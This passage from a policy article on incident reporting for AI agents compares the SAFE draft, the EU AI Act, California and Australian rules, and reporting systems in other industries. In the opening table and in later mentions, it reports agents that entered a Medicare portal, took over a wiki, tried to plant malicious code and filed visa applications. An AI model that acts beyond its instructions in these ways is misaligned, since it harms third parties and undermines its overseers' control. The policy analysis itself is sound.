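| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki | Probably not | Doubtful |
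| An OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare portal | No | Arguable, since any harm was outside the EU |
| An agent in the UK institute's tests tries to plant malicious code | No | No, because the attempt failed |
| Anthropic's model submits 20 visa applications | No | No |

The European answers are uncertain partly because nobody has settled what makes a breach "serious". It is also debatable how far the Act covers models that nobody has put on the market, and most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased model. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to the company. A separate European duty to report incidents with high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will not take effect before December 2027.

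American state law therefore covers almost none of the 2026 incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions, but this may change. Fladgate reports that on 18 September California's governor ordered a working group to recommend stronger AI safety laws within two months. California already has some of what a shared record would need, because SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents too and requires the state to publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027.

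Australia has moved faster since learning that an OpenAI agent had entered its Medicare portal. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes plans, announced on 10 November, for a new regulator, significant penalties and a duty to notify the government of incidents rapidly. A government review of the case recommended time-limited reporting of agents' cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour. It also recommended exploring protections for companies that report near misses. The government accepted these recommendations, but it has not published a draft law, and in its announcement it did not mention limits on how regulators may use the reports.

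### What nine other industries do

Lawmakers who want better reporting rules can draw on industries that have reported accidents for decades. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reviews the American reporting systems for nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, railways, workplace safety and healthcare. It first derives seven design dimensions from the literature, then classifies the existing systems by them and looks for common practices. The table applies these dimensions to SAFE and to the EU's reporting duty.

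| Dimension | Options in the study | SAFE draft | EU duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Mostly accountability |
| Who submits and receives reports | Users, victims, outsiders, companies, employees or governments | Members to the exchange | Developers to the AI Office |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Mainly security | All three |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazards, situations, near misses or harm | Incidents and certain near misses | Harm |
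| Enforcement | Voluntary or required by law | Voluntary to join, with agreed duties | Required by law |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Confidential |
| After the report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing and some disclosure | Regulatory action is possible |

The two columns differ most in the first row. The researchers found that systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for different choices in the other rows. An organisation that can't punish anyone hears about more small mistakes but has trouble getting reports of the worst ones. Most of the industries therefore run several systems side by side.

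Mandatory reporting usually covers rare, severe events and goes to a regulator. It can produce a lot of data. One analysis estimated that 90% of the reports in a US database on medical products are ones that manufacturers had to file. Mandatory reporting may also change behaviour. After American states required companies to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general, complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average, possibly because companies became more careful.

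However, legal thresholds exclude most of the incidents that people could learn from. In one hospital study, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, so a law that covered only major harm would have missed nearly all the reports. Voluntary channels are meant to collect these, and the study finds broad agreement that people who report their own near misses should not be punished for them.

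Companies also look for gaps in mandatory rules. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then failed to report thefts even when the criminals had also taken the encryption key. When states closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by about 13%. California's requirement that somebody be hurt leaves a much larger gap for agent incidents, which companies can easily use.

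Applied to agents, the pairing would legally require developers to report every unauthorised entry into a third party's system, whether or not anyone was hurt. The first report would be short and the company could amend it later, as the study suggests for severe AI incidents. Near misses would go to SAFE or a similar body, under strong protection. Regulators would not receive reports of failed password attempts, and operators could no longer keep a break-in private by choosing not to join an exchange.

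The study has limits as a guide. It covers American systems, does not weigh their costs against their benefits, and excludes incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system. It also gives reasons why the aviation model may not transfer to AI. AI companies compete fiercely, guard technical details, and lack the strong labour unions that help run some of aviation's voluntary programmes. Their products also cause harm in many industries at once.

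### Industry, independent or government control

Industry can act quickly. The SAFE draft appeared a week after the alliance launched, while Congress had passed nothing comparable. Companies also employ the people who understand the systems, and engineers may speak more openly to other engineers than to an official. But the public would have to trust companies to define what they must report and to report on themselves.

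An independent body would remove that conflict of interest. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, has no regulatory power and is insulated from politics. It lets outside experts and the companies involved take part in its investigations, and companies have a reason to cooperate because they gain access to the findings. But the law also gives it a right of access to the wreckage. An AI investigator without a similar right would depend on invitations, as the outside researchers did after the Hugging Face attack.

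Only a government can compel reports, punish failure to report, and protect those who report from lawsuits. It may also be the practical choice to run the exchange while there are so few developers. On the related question of who should test models before release, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that with roughly five leading laboratories, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry.

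Governments have weaknesses too. Regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad. Political support can also disappear. Trump dismissed safety warnings as a "hoax" in the same month he signed the accord. ETV Bharat reports that people in the industry doubt the US government's testing centre has the expertise and money to examine the newest models. Some government bodies don't want coercive powers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute says it does not want to mandate requirements and instead offers its expertise to an industry-wide effort.

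There is therefore a stronger case for dividing the work than for giving it to a single owner. A regulator should receive the compulsory reports of break-ins, and companies are well placed to design the tests and technical formats. Confidential reports of near misses should go to a public body that can't punish anyone, as they go to NASA in aviation. The nearest counterpart for AI in the United States is probably NIST, which writes standards and does not regulate AI companies. It would need money for analysts and a law to keep the reports from agencies that do regulate them.
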